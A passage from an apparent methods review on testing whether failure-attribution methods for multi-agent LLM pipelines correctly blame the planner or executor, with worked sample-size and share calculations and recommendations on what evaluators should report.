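If an attribution is meant to show what to change, the evaluator can test it by putting equal effort into improving the blamed component and, separately, an unblamed one. They then compare the gains on tasks that nobody used while making the repairs.

Improving only the blamed component isn't enough to confirm that the blame is correct, because almost any improvement may help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the researchers who developed the MAST failure taxonomy reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6% from design changes. Those gains show that the changes worked, but not that the failure labels had identified the right changes to make. The earlier studies that improved the lowest- or highest-ranked agent leave similar doubts when they don't include a comparison with another agent.

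Suppose a pipeline succeeds in 60% of runs, and an evaluator attributes its failures to the planner. The evaluator then spends equal amounts on improving the planner in one version and the executor in another. Over 400 runs of each, the version with the better planner succeeds in 68% and the other in 62%. The 95% interval for this 6-point difference runs from about −1 to 13 points. The evaluator would need about 1,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.

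"Equal cost" can mean equal developer time or equal extra spending per run, and the choice can decide the result. If the planner makes 2 of the 20 model calls in a run and the executor makes 18, an extra cent per run adds nine times as much per call when it is spent on the planner. A third version that spends the same money on retries is also useful. Canale and Soulis point out that rerunning one set of failed runs without any guidance repaired 6.90% of them.

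The person or model making the repairs shouldn't know which component the method blamed, since they might try harder on that one. A single pipeline can't validate an attribution method, because half the time a coin toss would also pick the component whose repair helps more. Even if the method picks that component in eight of ten pipelines, a coin would do at least as well 5.5% of the time.

The test also can't settle what caused past failures, because the component that caused most of them may not be the easiest to improve.

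### What to report

Anyone who attributes failures to a component should first state which question they are answering: what broke a run, which component does worse on average, or which one to change. They should also name the reference components, including their model and prompt versions, and state what replaced a component when it was absent.

Readers also need the number of tasks, the number of repeats per task and, for replays, the results without any correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would add a measurement of how often restored runs match the original without any edits. They found no such measurement for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

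If a judge assigned the blame, the report should give the judge's error rates along with the raw and corrected shares. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. The 4% to 53% interval above covers chance variation in both the natural and the planted failures, but not the possibility that planted faults are easier to spot.

The last figure is the share of failures that the evaluator didn't assign to one component. Some are failures that no agent caused, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason. Others have several defensible explanations, as In and colleagues argue. But a large unassigned share can also result from judge error, since *Verifying the Verifiers* found that weaker judges tend to blame defective tasks for failures that the agent caused.

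Leaving these runs out without mentioning them changes the result. Suppose that of 200 failures, an evaluator assigns 60 to the planner and 100 to the executors, and leaves 40 unassigned. The planner's share is 30% of all failures but 37.5% of the assigned ones. If all 40 unassigned failures were the planner's, its share of all failures would be 50%.
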